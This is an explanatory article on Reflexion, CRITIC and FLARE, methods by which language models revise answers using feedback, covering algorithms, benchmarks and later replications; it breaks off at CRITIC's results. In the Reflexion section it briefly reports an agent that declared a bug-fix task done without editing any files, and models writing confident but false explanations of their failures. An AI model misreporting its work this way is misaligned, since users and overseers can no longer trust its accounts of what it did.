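# Reflexion, CRITIC and FLARE: how language models use outside feedback to revise their answers

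## Feedback and revision at answer time: what the three methods share

Reflexion, CRITIC and FLARE are methods from 2023 for improving a large language model's output at answer time, without changing the model. In each, a program around the model detects a sign that the output may be wrong, adds new text to the model's input, and has the model write again. Reflexion does this after a whole attempt at a task fails, CRITIC after a draft is complete, and FLARE during writing, one sentence at a time.

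*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) deals with agents, which are language models that act in an environment such as a text game or a code compiler. When an agent fails, it is often told only that it failed. Reinforcement learning can use many such failures to improve the agent's behaviour, but it requires many practice runs and expensive retraining. Reflexion instead has the agent retry the task with written lessons from the failure added to its input.

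*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) addresses faults in finished answers, such as invented facts, broken code and offensive text. Further training can reduce these faults but requires large amounts of human annotation. CRITIC lets a model check a finished draft the way people check their own work, by looking things up or running the program.

FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation) addresses long answers. Systems that let a model consult documents commonly search once, using the user's question as the query. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a summary about Joe Biden, which may need his education history or the date of a campaign announcement. A search on his name may not find these. FLARE retrieves evidence while writing, before it keeps an uncertain sentence.

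### Tokens, probabilities and prompts

A language model takes a stretch of text, the prompt, and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. For example, Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, a set of lecture slides, asks how likely "fish" is to follow "Thanks for all the". The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Repeated runs give much the same answer if the system always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), but different answers if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

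A language model also answers questions by continuing a text. In Daniel Jurafsky's Stanford slides, *Transformers and Large Language Models*, the text begins with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the model continues it with the answer.

The token probability, *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y₍<ᵢ₎*), is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th token it produced, given the prompt *x* and all the output before that token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage, which shrinks as the passage grows. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. Measures of confidence therefore tend to use the average token probability or, as in FLARE, the lowest one. Whether low confidence goes with error depends on the model's calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are right. A correct token can also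 have a low probability, since several phrasings may work equally well and split the probability between them.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn a prompt into output probabilities. The weights can stay fixed after training, and the output will still change whenever the prompt does. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 performed better on a task when the prompt included worked examples, typically 10 to 100 of them, with no update to the weights. This is usually called in-context learning.

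Researchers only partly understand why adding feedback to the prompt works. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that, for a simplified transformer block (the repeating unit of these models), processing a prompt with extra context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly altered weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to more realistic blocks in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and checked it on simple regression tasks. The altered weights are only a way to describe the calculation; the stored weights don't change, so the effect disappears when the context is removed. Anything a system needs to carry from one attempt to the next must therefore be saved as text and put back into the prompt.

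The three methods also build on older techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest.

ReAct alternates such reasoning with actions. The model writes a thought and then a command. A program runs the command and pastes the result into the prompt as an observation, and the model continues from there. Shinn and colleagues give an example with a question about an actor from *Grown-Ups* and a role in the series *'Allo 'Allo!*. The model first writes that it needs to search for both titles, then searches for *Grown-Ups* and receives the opening of an entry on a 1980 BBC television film.

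Document retrieval supplies text that the model may have learned badly or not at all. A search component takes a query and returns a list of documents. The system places these before the user's question, and the model answers from both. Jiang, Xu and colleagues write the simplest case as *y* = LM([*Dₓ*, *x*]), where *x* is the question, *Dₓ* the documents found with *x* as the query, and *y* the complete answer.

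### Self-feedback, external feedback and oracle feedback

In their survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024) divide automated feedback by whether it comes from the model itself or from something outside it.

Self-feedback is a model's judgement of its own output, without any outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked for it with prompts such as "Review your previous answer and determine whether it's correct"; the model wrote a criticism and then answered the question again. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models using a second prompt that consisted of the question, the previous answer and an instruction to revise. Such a prompt contains no new evidence about the question.

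External feedback brings in evidence. Suppose a model writes a Python program to solve a word problem, and the interpreter stops with the error that the variable num_pizza is not defined. Nobody had established this before running the program. Gou and colleagues pass such error messages back to the model.

Oracle feedback uses the correct answer. Huang and colleagues reproduced earlier experiments of this type, in which a program compares each answer with the dataset's answer key and stops the revision as soon as the two match. Even if the model never sees the key, this helps it a great deal, because it can no longer replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes such set-ups as unrealistic because a person with a real question has no answer key.

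These labels fit individual experiments better than whole methods. Pan and colleagues list the language model as the source of Reflexion's feedback, whereas Kamoi and colleagues classify its question-answering experiment under oracle feedback and its game and programming experiments under external tools. Both classifications are defensible, because the model writes the explanation of what went wrong, but an answer key, a hand-written rule or test results can determine that an attempt failed. CRITIC revises every answer in one of its two settings and only those that the answer key marks as wrong in the other. FLARE uses the model's own token probabilities to decide whether to search, and takes its evidence from outside documents.

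### The common loop

Kamoi and colleagues describe self-correction as typically having three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. For Reflexion, CRITIC and FLARE, it helps to split the feedback stage in two, because the signal that triggers a revision can differ from the information that guides it.

A model first produces an output *y* from the task *x*. A feedback signal then indicates that *y* may be wrong. The system assembles some text *c* that was absent from the first prompt, and the model generates again, now from *x* and *c* together:

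*y*′ ~ *P*(· | *x*, *c*)

In CRITIC, *c* consists of the old draft and a critique of it, including the tool results. In Reflexion, it consists mainly of reflections, which are short texts the model writes about why an attempt failed and what to do differently. In FLARE, it is a set of retrieved documents, and the model also receives the sentences already accepted. The weights are the same in both generations, so any improvement must come from *c* or from chance in sampling a second time.

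A correct signal and a correct *c* do not guarantee a good revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this last step separately. They gave 19 models complete and exact reports of what was still wrong with a text, such as how many words to add or delete, and allowed up to eight revisions. Average success over three kinds of constraint ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size was not the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The tasks were narrow, and a word count is easier to report exactly than a flaw in an argument, but the large spread shows that acting on feedback is a separate ability.

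The three methods differ mainly in the timing of the feedback and in how much text they throw away.

| | Reflexion | CRITIC | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When feedback arrives | After a failed trial | After a finished draft | Before a sentence is kept |
| Where it comes from | An evaluator: the environment, a rule, tests, another model call or an answer key | Tools: a search engine, a Python interpreter or a toxicity scorer | The model's token probabilities trigger the search; Wikipedia or the web supplies the evidence |
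| What is rewritten | The whole attempt | The whole answer or program | One sentence |
| What is remembered afterwards | Usually the last one to three reflections | The latest draft and its critique, for the next round only | The accepted text; each new search replaces the earlier documents |

The properties in the table affect where each method can be used. Reflexion suits tasks that can be restarted, such as a text game, but not those with irreversible steps, such as sending an e-mail. FLARE in its main version requires access to token probabilities, which a model's provider may withhold. CRITIC can work with a model that only takes in and returns text, but it needs a tool that can give feedback on the draft. The short memories are partly due to the prompt length limits of models in 2023. To stay within them, Shinn and colleagues capped the number of stored reflections, and Jiang, Xu and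 colleagues discarded old documents.

### Measures and datasets

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the model's final answer is the same as the reference answer. It gives no credit for a near miss. Token-level F1 does, by counting the words that the two answers share. If the reference is "University of Delaware" and the model answers "University of Delaware in Newark", three of the model's five words are in the reference (precision 0.6) and all three reference words are in the answer (recall 1.0). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

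F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75

Exact match for the same answer is zero.

Neither measure reliably shows whether an answer is true. Gou and colleagues manually checked a sample of HotpotQA answers that an F1 threshold still classed as wrong after CRITIC had revised them. They attributed 49% of these errors to ambiguous, incorrect or outdated labels in the dataset, and counted the model's answers as correct in those cases.

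The usual measure for programs is pass@1, the share of problems for which the single submitted program passes the benchmark's tests. A system may revise its program any number of times before submitting, as long as it does not use those tests. Shinn and colleagues therefore had the model write its own tests. They noted that several earlier debugging methods relied on the benchmark's tests and so were not eligible for pass@1.

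AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a badly calibrated model whose confidence is always far too high can still have a good AUROC.

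Four datasets come up repeatedly:

- HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- 2WikiMultihopQA asks two-step questions, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?", where the model must first work out who the founder was.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- HumanEval asks for the body of a Python function from a description in words.

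The test samples were often small. Reflexion used 100 HotpotQA questions, CRITIC used 500, and FLARE used at most 500 from each of its datasets. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two separate runs may be due to chance.

The original experiments used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 class, and CRITIC's also used LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta. Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the scores are now of historical interest. Some of the benchmarks left little room for improvement even then. In 2023, Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 95.5% on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems before any revision, so revision could correct at most nine answers and risked spoiling the 191 that were already right.

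## Reflexion: retrying a failed task with written lessons

A Reflexion system has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes down what went wrong. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models, often the same one with different prompts.

Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal" reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improves a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, usually by changing weights. In Reflexion, the policy is the actor's weights plus its memory, and only the memory changes.

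### The algorithm

Let *x* be the task, *Mₐ* the actor, *Mₑ* the evaluator and *Mₛᵣ* the self-reflection model. The memory, *mem*, is a list of reflections that starts empty and may hold at most *Ω* entries. Trial *t* then runs as follows:

1. The actor works on the task and produces a trajectory, *τₜ* ~ *Mₐ*(· | *x*, *mem*). This is the full record of the trial, with every thought, action and observation.
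2. The evaluator scores it: *rₜ* = *Mₑ*(*τₜ*). The score is often just pass or fail.
3. If the trajectory passes, or no trials remain, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model writes a lesson, *srₜ* = *Mₛᵣ*(*τₜ*, *rₜ*, *mem*).
5. The system adds *srₜ* to *mem* and drops the oldest entry if there are now more than *Ω*.
6. The environment returns to its starting state, and trial *t* + 1 begins.

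Shinn and colleagues set *Ω* to 3 for games and question answering and to 1 for programming. A programming agent also receives its previous program and the test results, so its retry is more like an edit than a fresh start.

Step 4 is the hardest because a verdict of "fail" does not identify which of perhaps thirty actions caused the failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The self-reflection model has to work out the cause from the trajectory. The evaluator will score the next trial, but no component checks whether the lesson is true.

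### How the evaluator decides that a trial failed

ALFWorld is a set of text games in which an agent does household chores, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The game signals when a task is complete but not when the agent has failed. Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that ends the trial if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions. They also tried a language model as the judge. The baseline, a ReAct agent without reflections, started over under the same conditions, so it had as many chances as the Reflexion agent.

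For HotpotQA, the evaluator checks whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, which makes this oracle feedback. The agent may retry a question until it gets it right or fails three times in a row. Such a strict check can push an agent away from a good answer. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a case from their own extension of Reflexion. The agent answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the reference answer was "Stone Brewing", so the evaluator marked it incorrect. The agent kept searching for a better answer, and on the fifth trial it used up its permitted actions without giving any answer.

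For programming tasks, the model writes its own unit tests, each of which checks that the function returns the expected output for some input. The system discards tests that are not valid code and keeps up to six of the rest. If the program passes them all, the system submits it. Otherwise the model reflects and tries again.

### An example: the mug and the desk lamp

In one ALFWorld game, the agent must "examine the mug with the desklamp". On the first trial, it searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where it sees a mug, a lamp and several other things. It picks up the mug, then writes that it needs to find a lamp and tries to go to desk 1. It is already there, so nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. It writes that it has found a desk lamp there, tries twice to use it, and fails.

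In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its search and says it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there next time.

On the second trial the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. The first trial failed because the agent walked away from the lamp and then hallucinated one on the wrong desk, not because of the order of its steps, since it takes the mug before using the lamp both times. The reflection does not identify this mistake, but it records the lamp's location, which is enough for the agent to succeed on the retry.

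The agent's success on the HotpotQA question about *Grown-Ups* and *'Allo 'Allo!*, mentioned earlier, is harder to credit to the reflection. On the first trial, the agent looked up Gorden Kaye, the star of *'Allo 'Allo!*, and answered with Kaye's role, which was wrong. In the reflection that Shinn and colleagues print with this example, the agent recommends searching for Gorden Kaye. But on the second trial it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the cast of *Grown-Ups*, and answered correctly.

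### The original results

With GPT-3 as the actor and the hand-written rule as the evaluator, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 trials. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of the baseline, which stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. In the baseline runs, the agent often acted as if it had an item it did not have, and continued for many actions without detecting the mistake. Reflexion removed almost all of these errors.

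Shinn and colleagues tested two kinds of actor on 100 HotpotQA questions. They gave one the relevant Wikipedia text to reason from, while the other had to find the text using ReAct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Actor | Model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplied | text-davinci-003 | 60 | 77 |
| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 | 71 |
| Text supplied | GPT-4 | 68 | 80 |
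| ReAct search | text-davinci-003 | 30 | 55 |
| ReAct search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 38 |
| ReAct search | GPT-4 | 39 | 51 |

Every combination gained at least 12 points, and those using text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three models, gained the most. Shinn and colleagues also reported that no baseline agent solved a question on a later trial after failing it on the first, which would mean that the whole gain came from the reflections. In their replication with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Ozer and colleagues also found a 12-point gain, from 32% to 44% after five trials.

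The programming results, all with GPT-4, varied more. MBPP is a set of short programming exercises, and Leetcode Hard has 40 difficult problems published after GPT-4's training data ended.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one answer (pass@1, %) | Reflexion (pass@1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
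| Leetcode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Ozer and colleagues reproduced the HumanEval improvement in Python, measuring 81.7% for GPT-4 alone and 89.4% with Reflexion. The doubling on Leetcode Hard is weak evidence because Reflexion solved only six problems instead of three. On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than a single answer, which Shinn and colleagues attributed to wrong programs that passed the model's own tests.

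### What the tests and the reflections each contribute

To separate the effects of tests and reflections, Shinn and colleagues removed one at a time on the 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and adding tests without reflections left the score unchanged. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the model's fixes did not address them. With reflections but no tests, the score fell to 52% because the agent could not tell when a program was correct and kept editing until the program broke. Only the full system improved on the baseline, solving 68%.

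Each of these differences is only four problems out of 50, so the exact sizes mean little. The fall to 52% is still consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that models often change correct answers to wrong ones when asked to review them without outside information.

In a second experiment, Shinn and colleagues tested whether a written lesson helps the agent more than seeing its previous attempt. On HotpotQA with the text supplied, adding the previous attempt to the prompt improved the score, and adding a written lesson as well raised it by another 8 points. They took this as evidence that putting the failure into words is useful in itself.

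*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a more careful test on a harder task. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini try to fix 75 real bugs from Python projects and collected 181 failed repairs. They retried each failure from the original code under five conditions, including a plain retry with no memory, a retry with the transcript of the failure, and a retry with a lesson the model had written from that transcript.

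Plain retries fixed 29.8% of the failures. Every form of memory scored 5.5 to 9.9 points higher, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The lesson scored 1.7 points lower than the transcript, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7 points lower to 4.9 points higher. With the larger GPT-5.4, it scored 3.5 points lower. An 8-point advantage for the lesson, as in the 2023 experiment, therefore looks unlikely for the smaller model on this task, though a small advantage remains possible.

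The study also suggests that memory may help by making agents more likely to attempt a fix at all. In some first attempts the agent changed no files, and in one its only action was to declare the task done. In the main experiment, agents with a record of the failure were less likely to stop without editing anything. Simply telling the agent that the previous attempt had failed had no significant effect. Success depended more on the bug than on the type of memory, and 63 of the 181 failures stayed unsolved under every condition.

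### Failures on WebShop and with a weak model

Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion did not help in two cases. One was WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. They tested the agent on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it was not improving and its reflections were not useful. They thought shopping needed more varied exploration than the other tasks. ALFWorld shows the possible actions in the text, and Wikipedia tolerates imprecise searches, but a shop's search engine handles ambiguous queries badly.

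The other case was StarChat-beta, a small open-weight model. It averaged 26% on HumanEval over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that only stronger models can write useful corrections.

### Written lessons against plain retries

A model that samples its output at random may succeed on a second try without having learned anything. *Hippo* (2026) reports that on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, an agent without memory succeeded on 64.3% of individual attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. A fair test of Reflexion therefore gives the baseline, which retries without written lessons, the same number of trials.

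*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with three inexpensive models from 2026 on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. Both agents shared the first trial, and each then had up to five more. The table gives the percentage of cases solved.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 |
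| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is clearly more than chance (confidence interval 8 to 25 points). Reflexion can therefore help on WebShop, though in 2023 it seemed that it could not. But GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with reflections on both benchmarks, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

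Bai and colleagues also repeated the ALFWorld and HotpotQA experiments with GPT-4o mini, and Reflexion's original advantage over plain retries without memory almost disappeared. After six trials on ALFWorld, Reflexion had solved 76.1% of the tasks and plain retries 74.6%. After five trials on HotpotQA, Reflexion scored 49% and plain retries 50%. Plain retries started at 36%, so they solved 14 questions that the agent first got wrong. This contradicts the 2023 observation that baselines never recover, at least for this newer model.

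Reflexion and plain retries solved similar numbers of ALFWorld tasks, but Reflexion solved 15 that plain retries missed, and plain retries solved 13 that Reflexion missed. A reflection commits the agent to one explanation of the failure, which helps if the explanation is right but otherwise keeps the agent from trying something else. In one WebShop case, the agent that simply retried chose a different product and succeeded on the second trial, while the Reflexion agent was still failing on the sixth. When Bai and colleagues hid the reflections from the agent at random before a quarter of the later ALFWorld trials, the success rate rose to 81.3%. This was the best result of the five schedules they tried, though its lead over the others at the last trial could be due to chance.

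Reflections worked much better in *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write solvers for large optimisation problems. The study covered 12 recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. After a failure, the agent either started afresh or received its old code along with a diagnosis written by the same model. Retries with the old code and a diagnosis succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh starts. Some of the difference may come from keeping the old code, which the experiment did not test separately.

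The success of reflection depended heavily on the quality of the feedback. When a judge model had read the code and named the defect, for example that the program called its solution optimal without proving it, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. In most of the failures that remained, the agent had been told only that its solution was not good enough. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all 81 problems on the first attempt, so they did not need to retry. Given ten attempts, nine of the 12 models solved every problem by starting afresh each time, and ten did so with reflection.

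Results on other tasks are mixed or negative. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports that Reflexion scored below its own base model on the benchmark with the longest tasks. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested a variant that reflects during a single attempt. On commands involving several household devices, it lowered the scores of five of six models, including GPT-5 mini, which fell from 86.2% to 84.7%. Because this variant never retries the whole task, its results are better evidence about adding reflections to an agent's working text than about Reflexion itself.

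### Wrong and misleading lessons

*Honest Lying* (2026) reports that reflections go wrong when the feedback is only pass or fail. The model cannot tell from this feedback why it failed, but it writes a confident explanation anyway and treats it as fact in later trials. If a reflection wrongly states that an approach never works, the agent will not try that approach again and so will not discover the mistake.

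Ozer and colleagues found an extreme case in their replication. A HumanEval problem called "double_the_difference" asks for the sum of the squares of the odd positive integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote in its reflection that the function was supposed to double the difference of the elements, apparently a guess based on the function's name. It then rewrote the whole program to do that.

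More often, the lesson doesn't change the behaviour that caused the problem. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task. All eight had higher pass rates after reflection, but 85% of the attempts made after reflection repeated the original type of failure. Asking a model only to retry worked about as well as two of the reflection formats.

A partly correct diagnosis may be no better than none. *BenchTrace* (2026) scored reflections on whether they noticed the failure, found the step where it happened and explained it correctly. Agents avoided repeating a failure more often when the reflection did all three. When the reflection found the right step, whether or not it explained the failure, agents did somewhat worse than the rest. The reflection in the lamp example led to success despite a wrong diagnosis, but it also contained a fact about the game that was useful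 whatever had caused the failure.

One remedy is to replace the model's own diagnosis with failure signals collected by a program. Ye and colleagues report that when Dixit and colleagues did this in ALFWorld games where the agent was stuck, the share of memories that mentioned the correct target object rose from 0% to 86%.

### Several critics instead of one

MAR (Multi-Agent Reflexion) addresses the same problem by replacing the single self-reflection model with a debate. Ozer and colleagues noticed that when one model filled every role, it tended to repeat its original error. In programming tasks, it reproduced the same faulty loops and off-by-one mistakes.

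In MAR, several critics with different instructions each explain why the attempt failed. For questions, the critics are a verifier, a sceptic, a logician and a creative thinker; for programs, they have roles such as senior engineer and tester. The critics then respond to one another for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their views into one reflection. The actor, evaluator and memory work as in Reflexion.

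With GPT-3.5 Turbo, MAR raised the HotpotQA score from Reflexion's 44% to 47%, a gain of three questions. On HumanEval it scored 82.6%, against 76.4% for Reflexion and 67.1% for the model alone. The HumanEval comparison may favour MAR because it had up to three trials per problem, while the replication of Reflexion allowed two. MAR also needed about three times as many model calls. All the critics were the same model, so any gain came from the different instructions and additional text rather than different knowledge.

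### Lessons reused across tasks

The original Reflexion method discards its lessons when a task ends. *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps them as short, general rules and applies them to new tasks. The rules go into the prompt. A separate check can block an action that the environment does not allow, and the agent then chooses again or takes a safe default.

Using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Wu and colleagues collected rules over five rounds on 60 ALFWorld tasks and then tested them on the other 74. With these rules, the agent solved 87.8% of the test tasks in a single run, or 91.4% with the check on actions. Ordinary Reflexion reached 86.9% after six rounds on the test tasks themselves. The difference of 0.9 points amounts to less than one task, but the agent with stored rules needed no retries. ALFWorld is a favourable case because its tasks are very similar,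 and Wu and colleagues don't report a score on the 74 tasks for the model without memory.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that IBM uses in its products. The system extracts one to three lessons from each run and merges them into a smaller set of guidelines. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, a full set of 191 guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion by 9.5 points. The best amount of memory depended on the model, and strong models kept improving as the researchers added guidelines.

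A lesson that applies to many tasks can also harm performance on many of them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that lessons from failed runs helped agents more than lessons from successful ones, and that using both helped most. But with lessons from failures alone, agents failed 9.3% of the time on one benchmark and 9.4% on another at tasks they could otherwise have solved. The study recommends storing the original run with each lesson so that the agent can check the lesson against it.

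*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a lesson before storing it. Some harmful lessons helped on tasks like the one they came from, and they became safe once the researchers added a condition for when to use them.

Another weakness is that the model writes new lessons from old ones. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small games with hidden rules and compared two ways of playing eight rounds. In one, a single agent kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and passed on a 300-character note. Each agent in the chain saw only the previous note and its own round. Reflexion has much the same restriction, because its self-reflection model reads the stored lessons and the latest trajectory but not the earlier trajectories.

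All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, and for most of them eight agents got about as far as one agent did in four rounds. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the chain scored 1.65 out of 5 and the single agent 4.24. When the writers could read the full record of all earlier rounds, the chain scored 3.47 with notes of the same length, so note length was not the main cause. A writer who has seen only one round cannot find a rule that becomes apparent only after several. Instructions to record evidence or list open questions did not make up for this. A fairly easy remedy is to keep the old trajectories outside the prompt and write each new lesson from all of them.

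### Reflection before acting

Reflexion needs a failure to learn from, which is a problem when a failed action cannot be undone. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent reflect after it has made a plan but before it acts.

Wang and colleagues first compiled a list of typical planning mistakes for the system. They ran an agent three times on each practice question, selected the questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others, and had a model compare the runs. After merging and some manual editing, the list contained three types of mistake: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing a tool that cannot do the job, and reading sources too superficially. A reflector checks each new plan against this list and revises it where necessary. If the plan runs into trouble later, the agent makes a new one, which the reflector also checks.

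In one example, the agent needed the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to fetch the image from an archived copy. The reflector pointed out that the available tool could not retrieve images and suggested reading the page's source text instead, which led to the answer.

The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. With GPT-4.1, the basic agent answered 46.1% correctly, compared with 49.7% when it used Reflexion and 58.2% when it used PreFlect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 50.3%, 52.7% and 59.4%. The running cost with GPT-4.1 was about 18% higher than for the basic agent.

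The early timing does not explain the whole gain. With GPT-4.1, PreFlect scored 50.3% without the list of typical mistakes, hardly more than Reflexion, and 51.5% without the ability to replan during the task. The reflector flagged problems in 74% of plans, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many of those plans would have worked.

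## CRITIC: checking a finished draft with tools

In CRITIC, a model uses a tool to check whether its finished draft is right, whereas Reflexion starts after an attempt has been judged a failure. The same model writes CRITIC's draft, critique and correction.

### The verify-then-correct loop

Let *x* be the task, *p* a prompt with a few worked examples, *M* the model, *T* the tools and *n* the maximum number of corrections. The symbol ⊕ joins two texts. The algorithm that Gou and colleagues give then runs as follows:

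1. The model writes a first draft, *y₀* ~ *M*(· | *p* ⊕ *x*).
2. It checks the current draft with the tools and writes a critique, *cᵢ* ~ *M*(· | *p* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *yᵢ*, *T*).
3. If the model concludes in the critique that the draft is correct, the loop ends and the system returns *yᵢ*.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new draft, *yᵢ₊₁* ~ *M*(· | *p* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *yᵢ* ⊕ *cᵢ*).
5. The loop returns to step 2 with the new draft, unless the model has already made *n* corrections.

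The tool calls happen in step 2. The program adds the question "What's the problem with the above answer?" after the draft, and worked examples show the model how to respond. When the model writes a search query, the program runs it and returns the result, as in ReAct. The critique is everything between that question and the corrected answer, including the queries, the evidence and the model's comments on them. A person can read it to see why an answer changed.

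A model could choose its own tools if the worked examples showed it how, but Gou and colleagues assigned one tool to each type of task in their experiments.

### Search, Python and toxicity scores

| Task | Tool | Feedback | Maximum corrections | The loop ends early when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Google search | A short extract from the top web page | 3 | The answer stays the same for two corrections in a row |
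| Mathematics | Python interpreter | Any error message, and the value the program computed | 4 | The computed value stays the same for two corrections in a row |
| Reducing toxicity | Perspective API | A score for the worst type of toxicity in the text | 4 | The overall toxicity score is below 10% |

When given a question, the model first answers from memory, using chain-of-thought prompting. It then checks whether the answer is plausible, meaning that it is of the right kind, such as a name where the question asks for a name. It also checks whether the answer is truthful by searching for both the question and its proposed answer. It can search up to seven times, and each search returns an excerpt of at most 400 characters from one page.

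For mathematics, the draft is a Python program that stores its result in a variable named "answer". An error message is a clear sign of a fault, but a wrong value helps only if the model's critique identifies it as impossible. One published example, which includes both kinds of feedback, asks how many guests would make two party venues cost the same if one charges $200 plus $5 per guest and the other charges $25 per guest. The first program crashed, and the corrected program ran but gave 6.67 guests. The model's second critique stated that the number of guests must be whole and also corrected the formula to divide 200 by the difference between 25 and 5 instead of their sum, which gave the correct answer of 10.

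In the toxicity task, the model continues the opening of a text. Perspective API, a Google service, then scores the continuation for overall toxicity and for six specific types, such as insults and threats. A program turns the highest of the six specific scores into a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", and the model then writes a different continuation.

### An example: the screenwriter of "Evolution"

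One question is which screenwriter with credits for *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. In its draft, the model identifies the film as *The Family Man* and names David Diamond as its writer.

The model first checks that the answer is a name, then searches for the question. It finds an extract from the Wikipedia article on David Weissman, according to which Don Jakoby wrote the story for *Evolution* and turned it into a screenplay with Diamond and Weissman. The model concludes that Weissman co-wrote the Cage film. It then searches for the statement that Diamond co-wrote *The Family Man* and finds a page about Diamond and Weissman's long writing partnership. It writes that both men wrote the film and that the answer "needs major revision". Its new answer, David Weissman, matches the dataset's reference answer.

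Both men are credited with both films in the evidence, so Diamond was arguably a correct answer too, although Gou and colleagues present the revision as the correction of an untruthful fact. The search did show that the draft had left out a co-writer, and the model then happened to choose the name in the answer key.

In another example, the model was asked to name the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire. It answered Darryl Keen, then found that Keen had retired in July 2021 and that Alex Woodman had taken over that September. It revised its answer to give both names with their dates. This correction was useful, but it failed the exact match test because the dataset still listed only Keen.

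### Results with and without the tools

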